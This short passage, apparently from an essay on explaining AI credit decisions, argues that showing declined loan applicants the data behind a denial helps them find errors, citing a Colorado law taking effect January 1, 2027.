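Seeing the data behind a denial would help a declined applicant even without agreement on an attribution method. From January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and give them a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). An applicant whose credit utilization was misreported could then find the error even if no attribution method had included utilization in her list of reasons.
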